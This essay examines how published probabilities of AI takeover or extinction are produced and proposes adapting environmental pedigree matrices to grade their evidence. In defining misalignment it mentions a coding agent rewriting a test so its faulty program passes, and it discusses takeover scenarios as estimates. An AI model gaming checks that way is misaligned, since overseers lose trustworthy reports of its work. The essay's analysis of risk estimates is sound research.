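# Grading the Evidence Behind Published Probabilities of AI Misalignment and Takeover

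## Why a probability needs a record of how it was made

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders publish probabilities that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. People in the field call this number "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The probabilities listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

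Figures from organised surveys and tournaments look more sober. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100 among people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026.

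The organisers put three different questions to three different groups, so the roughly 66-fold gap between the first and last of these figures is not a disagreement over one question.

| Median | Event | Cause named | Deadline | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Extinction, or a world population below 5,000 | AI | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
| 5% | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Future AI advances | None | 1,321 AI researchers, autumn 2023 |
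| 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 2100 | 59 summit attendees, February 2026 |

If AI systems ran everything and a billion people lived on under their rule, the outcome would count as a yes in the second and third rows but a no in the first. That difference alone could explain much of the gap. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% and saw a significant further chance of permanent disempowerment. Another expected most of the danger to come from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a civilisational collapse, which the third question allows because it doesn't specify a cause.

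A probability also depends on the conditions it assumes. All three medians account for the chance that very capable AI never arrives, or arrives late. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 among those who answered was 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption. A newspaper could correctly report either number as the superforecasters' view.

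A published probability can also depend on who was asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. The slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an evening on AI and extinction are also an unusual group. A reader given only "50%" or "5%" could not tell who was asked, when, or in what words.

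### Misalignment, takeover and existential catastrophe

Defining the terms removes some of the confusion. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Most misalignment is undramatic, such as when a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. *Existential catastrophe* means human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

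Misalignment need not lead to takeover, and a takeover could leave many people alive. AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without taking over, for instance if a small group used obedient AI systems to build a pathogen or make a dictatorship permanent.

The same beliefs can produce very different published probabilities, depending on the event being estimated. In the discussion beneath *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a guess by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction within three centuries about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. Either number could be published as his estimate, depending on whether a journalist asked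 about takeover or extinction.

None of the three medians in the table is a probability of takeover by misaligned AI. The 0.38% figure excludes any takeover with more than 5,000 survivors, and the other two medians include catastrophes that involve no takeover.

### Degrees of belief and measured frequencies

All these figures are *subjective probabilities*, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. One way to interpret such a number is as a price. Someone who sincerely believes an event has a 10% chance of happening would pay up to ten cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it does. This interpretation works less well for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. A measured frequency, by contrast, is one count divided by another, such as the number of flights that crashed divided by the total number of flights.

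People often hear a probability based on judgement as if it were based on counted cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likened a one-in-10 AI risk to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the stakes but misleads about the evidence, because Boeing's engineers would have test flights, component failures and earlier aircraft to count, while nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI.

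The rules of probability constrain how beliefs fit together but don't set the starting number, so two people can put takeover at 1% and at 60% without either making an arithmetical mistake. The rules do forbid rating a narrower event as more probable than a broader one that contains it, and the survey answers give some cause for concern on this point. Grace and colleagues asked another random group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by human *inability to control* future AI systems. That is one way for "future AI advances" to cause the same outcome, so it cannot be the likelier of the two. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the figure for the broader question. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but a group with firm and coherent views would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

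Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he also told CNN, as Axios reported, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the 2022 tournament, is more guarded, acknowledging that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events.

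The numbers can still be useful. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, defends collecting them. She argues that the answers refuted many people's assumption that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. She also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future, stated or not, when they decide whether to hurry or regulate a technology. Grace would still treat the results as rough estimates, better used to prompt closer study than as exact numbers to act on. That seems right, but some estimates have much stronger support than others, and a percentage alone doesn't show the difference.

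### A notation that keeps the record

Environmental scientists ran into this difficulty decades ago with numbers for things like future warming or the value of a wetland. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) reports that the people who make a measurement usually have a fair idea of how good it is, but other scientists and policymakers who use the number tend to presume it is good. Only specialists in the method remember that it may not be.

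In their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed reporting a quantity with five entries: Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. They called the system NUSAP, after the entries' initials.

Suppose a friend says that the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes. The Numeral is 40 and the Unit is minutes. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL notes in its guidance that a unit may carry extra information such as a date, so "minutes by car on a weekday morning" would be more useful. The Spread is the range of error or variation around the number, perhaps ten minutes either way. The Assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, which can be as simple as the word "optimistic" if the friend tends to underestimate travel times. The Pedigree is an account of how the number was produced. In this case, the friend has made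 the trip twice, some years ago, before the roadworks. A taxi firm with a log of 300 morning trips might also say 40 minutes, and a traveller could tell which estimate to trust only from the Assessment and the Pedigree.

PBL uses the fourth entry for verbal qualifiers like "optimistic" or "pessimistic", or for an instrument's systematic error. Costanza and colleagues instead use it for a grade between 0 and 1, which they calculate by scoring the pedigree. They rewrote one forecast of global warming over the following 40 years as 3°C, ±50%, with a grade of 0.5.

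An unreliable probability needs more than wider error bars. In the theory of subjective probability, doubt about a probability has to be expressed as another probability, a distribution over distributions, and Costanza and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what that means. Their scheme has a separate entry for reliability, so a reader can see whether an estimate is vague, badly founded, or both.

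### Tight clusters can miss

Spread and pedigree are independent, which Costanza and colleagues explain with the example of a marksman. Shots can cluster tightly but land well away from the bullseye if the rifle's sight is misaligned, or scatter widely around the bullseye if the sight is accurate but the marksman's hand is unsteady. A marksman can check the target, but scientists usually can't see the true value they are trying to estimate. They can measure how tightly their results cluster, but they can judge accuracy only indirectly, from long experience of how the method behaves.

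How much estimates vary is separate from how well they are sourced. For example, a taxi log may show airport trips ranging from 25 to 70 minutes, which is a wide range from a reliable source. Three friends may all say the trip takes exactly 40 minutes because they heard it from the same cousin.

A case similar to the cousin's has occurred in AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the same question, word for word, that human researchers had answered. The models' mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Someone who treated the models' answers as 241 independent estimates could divide their standard deviation, 4.6 percentage points, by the square root of 241 and get a standard error of the mean of about 0.3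 points. The same calculation gives roughly twice that for the 1,321 researchers, so the models would seem more precise.

The calculation fails because the models' answers are not independent. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include published expert polls, and their developers' training choices. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. Models released since March 2026 agree with one another even more closely than older ones. Kauk allows that this might reflect the models' growing knowledge of their own abilities, but more shared training data would have the same effect. Until someone can tell which explanation is right, the close agreement is mostly evidence that the models share the same influences.

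### One estimate written out

The researchers' 5% looks like this in the five-part form:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 5 (the median answer) |
| Unit | Per cent probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no end date; judged in autumn 2023 |
| Spread | Middle 90% of 1,321 answers: 0% to 70% |
| Assessment | Educated guess; direction of any error unknown |
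| Pedigree | *(blank)* |

Even the easy rows take some care. The spread here is disagreement between people, but readers could mistake an unlabelled "±" for the survey's sampling error, which is far smaller. Grace and colleagues call a respondent's prediction an "educated guess" and add that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

To fill in the last row, we would need to know what evidence the respondents had, how they got from it to a number, and whether anyone has checked that method against events. The same information is missing for the 0.38% and the 25%, and for nearly every individual figure between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. How strong is the evidence behind each of these probabilities, if people must explain how they arrived at both high and low estimates?

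## How pedigree matrices work in environmental assessment

Environmental scientists fill in the Pedigree row using a table called a pedigree matrix. Each column covers one aspect of how a number was produced, and each row pairs a score with a short description for each column. People who disagree about a number's quality can then at least find the cell they disagree about. The original matrix, in Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1990 book, had four columns, and Costanza and colleagues reduced it to three in 1992.

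| Score | Quality of model | Quality of data | Degree of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory, many validation tests, causes understood | Controlled experiments, statistically valid samples | Total: "all but cranks" |
| 3 | Theoretical model, few validation tests, causes hypothesised | Historical or field data, some direct measurements | High: "all but rebels" |
| 2 | Computational model, engineering approximations | Calculated data, indirect measurements, handbook estimates | Medium: "competing schools" |
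| 1 | Statistical processing, simple correlations, no causes | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Low: "embryonic field" |
| 0 | Definitions or assertions | Pure guesses | None |

The assessor picks the best-fitting description in each column. A correlation with no known cause scores only 1 as a model, because it could stop holding at any time. A computer simulation scores 2, which also reflects the lack of an effective theory, since the scientists would have used one if they had it. Most environmental data can't score above 3, because researchers can't run controlled experiments on systems such as river basins.

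The acceptance column rates how other experts have received a number. A number that competing schools disagree about scores 2, while one from an embryonic field, too young to have established schools, scores 1. Costanza and colleagues included the column because a number with good theory and data behind it can still be doubtful if it hasn't survived peer review. Experts can also agree on a false number, which would still score well in this column.

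The bottom rows matter most for grading a forecast. In the 1992 matrix, an educated guess scores 1 for data and a pure guess scores 0. In the 1990 original, which the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reprints in a report on assumptions, an "expert guess" scores 0. The same expert's guess therefore scores one point higher under the later matrix.

Costanza and colleagues tried their matrix on the forecast of 3°C of warming, ±50%, which the World Resources Institute had published as a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. They scored it 2 in every column. They judged that the forecast rested on a computational model rather than an effective theory, because atmospheric science had severe uncertainties over very long and very short timescales. The inputs were better than educated guesses, but few came from instrument readings. Acceptance seemed medium, since the critic they cite had attacked the policy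 conclusions more than the figure.

The scores add up to 6 out of 12, so the grade is 0.5. This is not the probability that the forecast was right, and it is unrelated to the ±50%. Costanza and colleagues call the scale a "simple and suggestive index" and round every grade to one digit.

### Carrying grades through a calculation

Most numbers that reach a policymaker come from other numbers, so Costanza and colleagues also proposed an arithmetic for grades. When an analyst adds two quantities, the grade of the total is the average of their grades, weighted by size. In symbols, if quantity E has grade e and quantity F has grade f:

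grade of (E + F) = (E × e + F × f) / (E + F)

Suppose a town burns 1,000 tonnes of metered coal, graded 0.8, and roughly 200 tonnes of unmetered firewood, graded 0.2. Weighted by tonnage, the total of 1,200 tonnes has a grade of (800 + 40) / 1,200, or 0.7. The firewood figure is poor, but it lowers the grade only slightly because it is a small part of the total.

Under the *weak-link rule*, a product takes the lowest grade among its factors, because an error in any factor passes through to the whole product. For example, a figure for soot per tonne that is ten times too high makes the soot total ten times too high. If the analyst multiplies the town's 1,200 tonnes of coal by a soot figure with a grade of 0.3, the total also has a grade of 0.3, even if the coal company measured the tonnage carefully.

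The rule is lenient in that it gives a product of five factors graded 0.3 the same 0.3 as a product with only one such factor, although five offer more chances for a serious mistake.

When spreads are combined, absolute errors add up in sums and differences, and percentage errors add up in products and quotients. Subtracting two numbers that are close together can therefore produce a large percentage error. Costanza and colleagues give the example of 95 ± 1 minus 92 ± 1, which leaves 3 ± 2, so two numbers known to about 1% produce one known only to within two-thirds of its value.

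They therefore cut the grade in such cases. The cut is 50% when the difference is less than twice the average spread, and it shrinks to zero as the difference grows to five times the spread. In the example, the difference is three times the spread, so the grade falls by a third, say from 0.6 to 0.4.

If two independent methods give nearly the same answer, the grade rises by up to 50%, on the reasoning that two unrelated procedures are unlikely to make the same mistake. The size of this increase is arbitrary. Costanza and colleagues admit the same of the similar rule for subtraction, and they expected users to adjust the details. They also noticed that grades nearly always fall during a calculation, so many computations that people accept as reasonable would turn out to be of very low quality.

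### What is an acre of marsh worth?

Costanza and colleagues applied the whole system to an earlier study of Louisiana wetlands that Costanza had co-written. The study valued an acre of wetland in two ways. The first added up what people would be willing to pay for its separate benefits, such as shrimp, trapping and storm protection. The second used the total solar energy that the ecosystem captures as an indicator of its economic value, a connection that Costanza and colleagues call controversial.

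| Element | Dollars per acre per year | Spread | Scores (model, data, acceptance) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection | 170 | ±20% | Calculated from parts | 0.6 |
| Option and existence values | 500 | ±50% | 1, 0, 1 | 0.2 |
| Total willingness to pay | 700 | ±40% | Calculated | 0.3 |
| Energy method | 700 | ±25% | 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two methods | 700 | ±30% | Calculated | 0.6 |

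Option value is what people would pay to keep the chance of using the marsh later, and existence value is what they would pay just to know it is there. The original study had only question marks in that row. Costanza and colleagues felt able to enter a rough figure, based on studies of other areas, because they could also record that its quality was poor.

The weighted mean then gives the total of $170 in well-supported benefits and $500 in guesswork a grade of 0.3. Because this total is close to the energy method's $700, the average of the two methods receives the bonus for agreement, which raises its grade to 0.6, higher than either method's own grade.

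That last step looks too generous. The two methods agree only because of the $500 guess, which scored 0 for data. Without it, they give $170 and $700. The energy estimate was also already in print when Costanza and colleagues chose the $500 figure. They may well have chosen it on its merits, but two estimates aren't independent if the people making one can see the other. Kauk's 241 language models would get the same bonus for agreement, although their estimates aren't independent either.

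Finally, Costanza and colleagues converted the annual value into a present value, the sum today that is worth as much as all future benefits. They divided the annual value by a discount rate of 5% ±50%, which they graded 0.4. The result was about $15,000 an acre, ±80%, and the weak-link rule lowered its grade from 0.6 to 0.4. Better shrimp counts would hardly improve this estimate, but work on the discount rate or existence values might.

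### Fit, method and validation

Later users of NUSAP changed the columns to suit their own material. In 1999 an employee of RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, accused it of deceiving the public with poorly validated computer models that contained hardly any measurements. According to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which was part of RIVM until 2006, the accusation set off a long Dutch debate about models. In the following years, Dutch researchers were among the most active developers of pedigree matrices.

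PBL, as the agency is now known, prints a matrix in its guidance that researchers drew up in 2001 for data on emissions.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, large samples of direct measurements | Best practice in a well-established discipline | Against independent measurements of the same thing, over a long domain |
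| 3 | Good fit | Field data, small samples of direct measurements | Reliable and common, or the best that an immature discipline has | Against independent measurements of something closely related, over a shorter period |
| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled data, indirect measurements | Acceptable, but experts disagree on its reliability | Against measurements that are not independent |
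| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The "proxy" column has no counterpart in the 1992 matrix. It covers how closely what was measured matches what someone wants to know. A gauge in the city centre may record ozone perfectly and still be a poor guide to what people breathe in the suburbs. Validation now has its own column. In 1992 an assessor considered it only as part of the model's quality, so a respected theory could make up for a lack of checking. The acceptance column is gone, but the method column includes some of what it covered, since a score of 2 there means that experts don't agree on a method's reliability.

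If the taxi firm's log of 300 morning trips to the airport leaves out the walk to the terminal, it is a good fit but not an exact one, so it scores 3 for proxy. It contains real trips under uncontrolled conditions, which earns another 3, and it scores 3 for method because keeping a log is reliable and common. If nobody has compared the log with another record, it scores 0 for validation. PBL calculates overall strength by dividing the sum of the scores by the highest possible sum, which here gives 9/16, or about 0.56. If the firm compared its times with independent records of a bus on nearly the same route, validation would rise to 3 and overall strength to 0.75.

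A quantity scored 4, 4, 4 and 0 would also have a grade of 0.75, although nobody had ever checked it. Readers can see that kind of gap in the list of scores, or *profile*, but not in the grade.

### Nineteen experts and an energy model

The most thorough early test of these methods was on TIMER, a model of world energy use that helped produce emission scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) describe in *Uncertainty management in complex models* how they assessed one of TIMER's carbon dioxide emission scenarios.

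TIMER has 300 input variables, too many for a group of people to discuss. The researchers first ran a sensitivity analysis, varying inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values to see how much projected emissions changed. They changed one input at a time, but from many starting combinations, because an input's effect often depends on the values of the others. About a third of the inputs made a substantial difference. From these, and from an interview with one of the modellers, they selected 39 parameters and sorted them by similarity into 18 clusters.

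Nineteen experts met in June 2001 for a two-day workshop in the Dutch village of Loosdrecht. They split into three groups, and each group worked through 18 cards, one for each cluster of parameters. For each card, the experts discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the parameters and then scored them individually. The matrix had the four columns above plus a fifth for theoretical understanding, which ran from 0 ("crude speculation") to 4 (well-established theory). The experts also judged how much preferences, politics or optimism could influence each parameter.

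Most parameters had an average strength between 0.3 and 0.6. Theory scored slightly better than empirical basis, and validation was low throughout. Van der Sluijs and colleagues connect this pattern with scenario studies' focus on the future, which makes them depend on theory. Some of the weakness is unavoidable, since nobody can compare a parameter for a future decade with measurements from it. But modellers can test a method on past decades, so a forecast need not score 0.

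So many averages fell within a narrow range that the strength scores did little to distinguish the parameters. Van der Sluijs and colleagues suspect that averaging was partly responsible, because a high score from one expert cancels out a low score from another. They also drew "kite diagrams", which show the lowest and highest scores on each criterion rather than an average. The area within the lowest scores is green, the area between the lowest and highest is amber, and the area beyond the highest is red. A large amber area means that the experts disagreed about how good the evidence was, which is a problem with the scores themselves and needs separate treatment.

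### The diagnostic diagram

A low pedigree score doesn't always matter. If a parameter could double without changing the projected emissions, it doesn't need to be measured better. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plotted each TIMER parameter on a *diagnostic diagram*, with its influence on the result on the vertical axis and its pedigree strength on the horizontal axis. The strength axis runs backwards, from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so influential parameters with weak support appear at the top right, in what they call the "danger zone". This zone has no sharp border.

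Parameters at the top left strongly influence the result but are well supported. The result may still be very uncertain, but only because the quantity itself varies, like the trip times in the taxi log. In the danger zone, the uncertainty comes from poor knowledge, which research might improve.

Three of the TIMER parameters lay close to the danger zone. The first was structural change, the shift in an economy's make-up as it develops, which strongly affects energy demand. Energy models represent it in a highly idealised way, based on little theory or data. The second, the population growth scenario, had slightly better support. The third was the rate at which energy efficiency improves regardless of price, which had fairly weak theory behind it and little data to check it against, although experts' ratings of it varied.

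Van der Sluijs and colleagues point out that the diagram can misplace parameters that are poorly understood. Analysts measure a parameter's influence by running the model, but if they know very little about the parameter, they have probably represented it badly. Their example is the TIMER parameter for nuclear fuel depletion, which has almost no strength and moderate influence. A better representation might move it up or down the diagram. A weak parameter that appears to have little influence therefore deserves some suspicion, because the estimate of its influence depends on the same weak knowledge.

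They also conclude that energy modelling was a young field in which more research might at first *increase* the uncertainty by uncovering complications nobody had considered. A widening range of estimates can therefore be a sign of progress, and a narrow range may only reflect too little research.

### Grading assumptions

Some weak points in a calculation are assumptions rather than numbers. An analyst may assume that a trend will continue, or that a relationship is a straight line, without attaching a figure to the choice. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency designed a separate matrix for assumptions, with scores from 0 to 2, meant to show how much room an analyst had to let personal values, training or convenience affect the choice. The agency argues that no one can establish whether they did affect it, because analysts are unaware of some of the influences on them.

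An assumption's score depends on six criteria. It gets 2 for *situational limitations* if a lack of time, money or data hardly affected it, and 0 if the analyst would have assumed something totally different without those limits. *Plausibility* runs from plausible down to fictive or speculative. *Choice space* is the number of available alternatives, and an assumption with many scores low because the analyst had more room to follow personal preferences. Two criteria cover agreement, one among other analysts and one among stakeholders such as affected businesses or residents. The last is sensitivity to the analyst's own views and interests. A seventh column records the assumption's influence on the final result, with 0 for the greatest influence. This lets users draw a diagnostic diagram without building a new model for every alternative.

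The agency tested the matrix on a forecast of deaths and hospital admissions from ozone in the Netherlands up to 2030. The calculation went in five steps from population and economy to emissions, ozone levels, exposure and finally deaths. The researchers found 18 assumptions in documents and interviews. Workshop participants added others, including the assumption that ozone directly causes the deaths, which brought the total to about two dozen. The participants voted for the assumptions they considered most important, and 14 received at least one vote.

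The assumption ranked most worrying was that statistical error in the risk figures from two Dutch health studies was the only source of uncertainty in the step from ozone levels to deaths. Participants gave it an average of 0.7 out of 2 on the six criteria and 0.2 for influence, which put it well inside the danger zone. They considered another assumption equally influential, that changes in the mix of air pollutants would leave the risk from ozone unchanged, but it averaged 1.4 on the criteria and so was much less of a concern. Although the first assumption was about the forecast's published error range, readers could not have learned of either assumption from that range.

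PBL's later guidance recommends a five-point scale instead of a three-point one. When an assumption is weak and influential, analysts can test how much the result depends on it, replace it, or run the whole calculation several times with different assumptions and publish all the answers. The last option is preferable when people disagree and nobody can settle the matter. The information accompanying the results, which PBL compares to the leaflet in a box of medicine, should name the key assumptions, the weak links and the alternatives that the analysts rejected.

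### Turning scores into error bars

These methods all keep the pedigree separate from the spread, but life-cycle assessment uses the pedigree to widen the spread. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's emissions and resource use from raw materials to disposal, which can involve thousands of figures of mixed quality. Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, developed a procedure using the energy needed for a kilogram of rye bread as an example. They scored each figure on five indicators and converted the scores into additional uncertainty, which a computer could carry through to the total. An encyclopedia of the field still has an entry on the approach, *Pedigree matrix* (Amini Toosi, 2026).

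The best-known use of the pedigree matrix is in ecoinvent, a large database for life-cycle assessment. The scale there runs the opposite way, with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst and the default. *Reliability* depends on whether the data come from verified measurements or from estimates. *Completeness* depends on how many of the relevant sites the data cover. The other three indicators measure how far the data are from the case at hand in time, geography and technology, much as the proxy column does in the Dutch matrix. In *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory* (Weidema 1998), seven people mostly agreed on such scores.

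The conversion assumes that errors multiply. A value is as likely to be 20% too low, in proportional terms, as it is to be too high by the matching factor, and it can never be negative. Statisticians call this a lognormal distribution, because the logarithms of the possible values form a bell curve. Each score adds a fixed amount to the variance of that curve, which measures its width:

σ² = σ²(basic) + σ²(reliability) + σ²(completeness) + σ²(time) + σ²(geography) + σ²(technology)

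The basic term covers the ordinary variation and measurement error that even perfect data would have. According to ecoinvent's help page *Uncertainties*, the published figure is the median. The 95% range extends from the median divided by e^(2σ) to the median multiplied by e^(2σ), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose we have a figure of 10 kilowatt-hours per batch for a bakery oven's energy use, and the figure has the following history. The example is invented, but the variances come from ecoinvent.

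| Indicator | What is known about the figure | Score | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic uncertainty | Default for electricity use | None | 0.0006 |
| Reliability | An industry expert's estimate | 4 | 0.008 |
| Completeness | One relevant bakery | 4 | 0.002 |
| Time | 12 years old | 4 | 0.008 |
| Geography | Another area with similar production conditions | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Technology | A related type of oven | 4 | 0.04 |
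| Total | | | 0.0587 |

The square root of 0.0587 is about 0.242, and e^(2 × 0.242) is about 1.62. The 95% range therefore runs from 10 divided by 1.62 to 10 multiplied by 1.62, or 6.2 to 16.2 kilowatt-hours. With a score of 1 on every indicator, only the basic variance would remain, and the range would be 9.5 to 10.5. The type of oven accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. If the bakery found data on the right oven and changed nothing else, the range would narrow to between 7.6 and 13.1.

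*Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a GHG Protocol guide to reporting greenhouse gas emissions, gives companies an older form of the same calculation. Its example is a toner cartridge that prints 50,000 pages, with total emissions of 155 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent and a range of 141 to 170. The printing paper contributes 69% of the uncertainty and the electricity for printing another 28%, while the materials in the cartridge contribute little. The main advantage of converting pedigree scores into uncertainties is that a company can see which data to improve first, which would be much harder with thousands of separate scores.

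The conversion also loses information. A reader who sees "6.2 to 16.2" can't tell whether the oven's energy use really varies that much or whether somebody guessed. According to ecoinvent, the range also leaves out human mistakes and the possibility that the model is wrong, for instance because it uses a straight line for a relationship that curves. The first column of the 1992 matrix rated the quality of the model, but none of the five indicators does. Ciroth (2012) notes in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent* that the variances come from expert judgement. They would therefore not score well in a pedigree matrix themselves.

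The conversion would do more harm than good for a probability of AI takeover. Even with the worst score on all five indicators, using the basic variance for electricity gives a range of only a factor of 2.5 in each direction. That may be reasonable for an oven's electricity use, which physics limits. But a 60% chance of takeover would have an upper end of 150%, which is impossible. The AI researchers' median of 5% would have a range of 2% to 12.5%, although the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

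## A scoring sheet for AI takeover estimates

Assessors therefore have to report pedigree scores beside a probability of AI takeover, without using them to adjust its range. The older matrices need some changes first, because they were designed for quantities such as emissions. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) explain in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* that the criteria in a pedigree matrix depend on the type of claim. An assessor would want to know how closely tree rings follow temperature when scoring an estimate for the year 1300, but would first want to know what event a researcher meant when scoring a probability mentioned in an interview.

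### Earlier attempts to rate the estimates

The closest precedent is *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, in which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources on hazards ranging from asteroids to AI. They distinguished ten methods and rated each from Very Low to High on four criteria. These six show the range:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
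|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured expert panels | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very Low | High |

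Analytical arguments include the "doomsday argument", which uses the number of people who have lived so far to estimate how long humanity will last. A fault tree is a diagram of the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause a large one, with a probability for each. On a structured panel, experts typically read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group.

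Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a reply the same year. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary of the reply, points out that the methods rated as giving the best results are also rated the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox agreed that this trade-off exists, but argued that researchers could easily do better on both counts. Many of the improvements they had recommended, such as explaining the reasoning and stating how uncertain it is, take little effort. They suspected that researchers left these things out mainly to protect their reputations, since admitting doubt makes a judgement look weaker and explaining the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

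Ratings of methods can't replace ratings of individual estimates, because people can apply any method well or badly. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, yet both would get a "Low" for rigour.

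Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, gave most estimates of total risk a "subjective quality weighting". The weights were 10 for a survey at a 2008 conference, 3 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 for most individuals, but the estimates for AI have no weights. A single weight also doesn't show readers what is wrong with an estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers the evidence for misaligned, power-seeking AI but does not score published probabilities.

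In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. Their answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then:

p = C / (C + N)

The probability from this formula does not reflect the expert's ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance would state a probability of 25%, and so would an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first has weighed a complete body of evidence and the second has almost none, which a policymaker would want to know. The three numbers show this difference, but they are still the expert's own judgement, and Lohn acknowledges that they attempt to quantify the unknowable. They also omit where the evidence came from, which a pedigree records.

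Nobody appears to have published pedigree scores for AI risk estimates.

### The six criteria

The sheet below adapts the environmental matrices to such estimates.

| Criterion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | Named authors, defined event, full reasoning, declared interests | One of these incomplete | Named authors, but only partial reasoning or a loosely defined event | Named authors, vague event, hardly any reasoning | Bare number |
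| 2. Method | Established, with known performance on similar questions | Established, or the best a young field has; performance on similar questions partly known | Recognised, but experts dispute its reliability here | Preliminary or improvised, reliability unknown | No discernible method |
| 3. Empirical basis | Controlled experiments, large samples of direct measurements | Field data, small samples of direct measurements | Modelled data, indirect measurements | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Crude speculation |
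| 4. Peer acceptance | All but cranks | All but rebels | Competing schools | Low, as in an embryonic field | None |
| 5. Fit to the event | Exactly the event of concern | Nearly the same event | Correlated, but a different event | Weakly related | Not clearly related |
| 6. Validation | Independent measurements of the same thing, or many known outcomes of the same kind | Independent checks on something closely related, over a shorter period | Checks on a limited range of cases, or with data that aren't independent | Weak and very indirect checks | None |

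Method, Empirical basis, Fit to the event and Validation come from the emissions matrix in PBL's guidance, where Fit is called "proxy representation". Peer acceptance comes from the 1992 matrix of Costanza and colleagues. This sheet has no row for model quality, which is a column in their matrix, so an estimate that rests on an untested theory loses points under Method.

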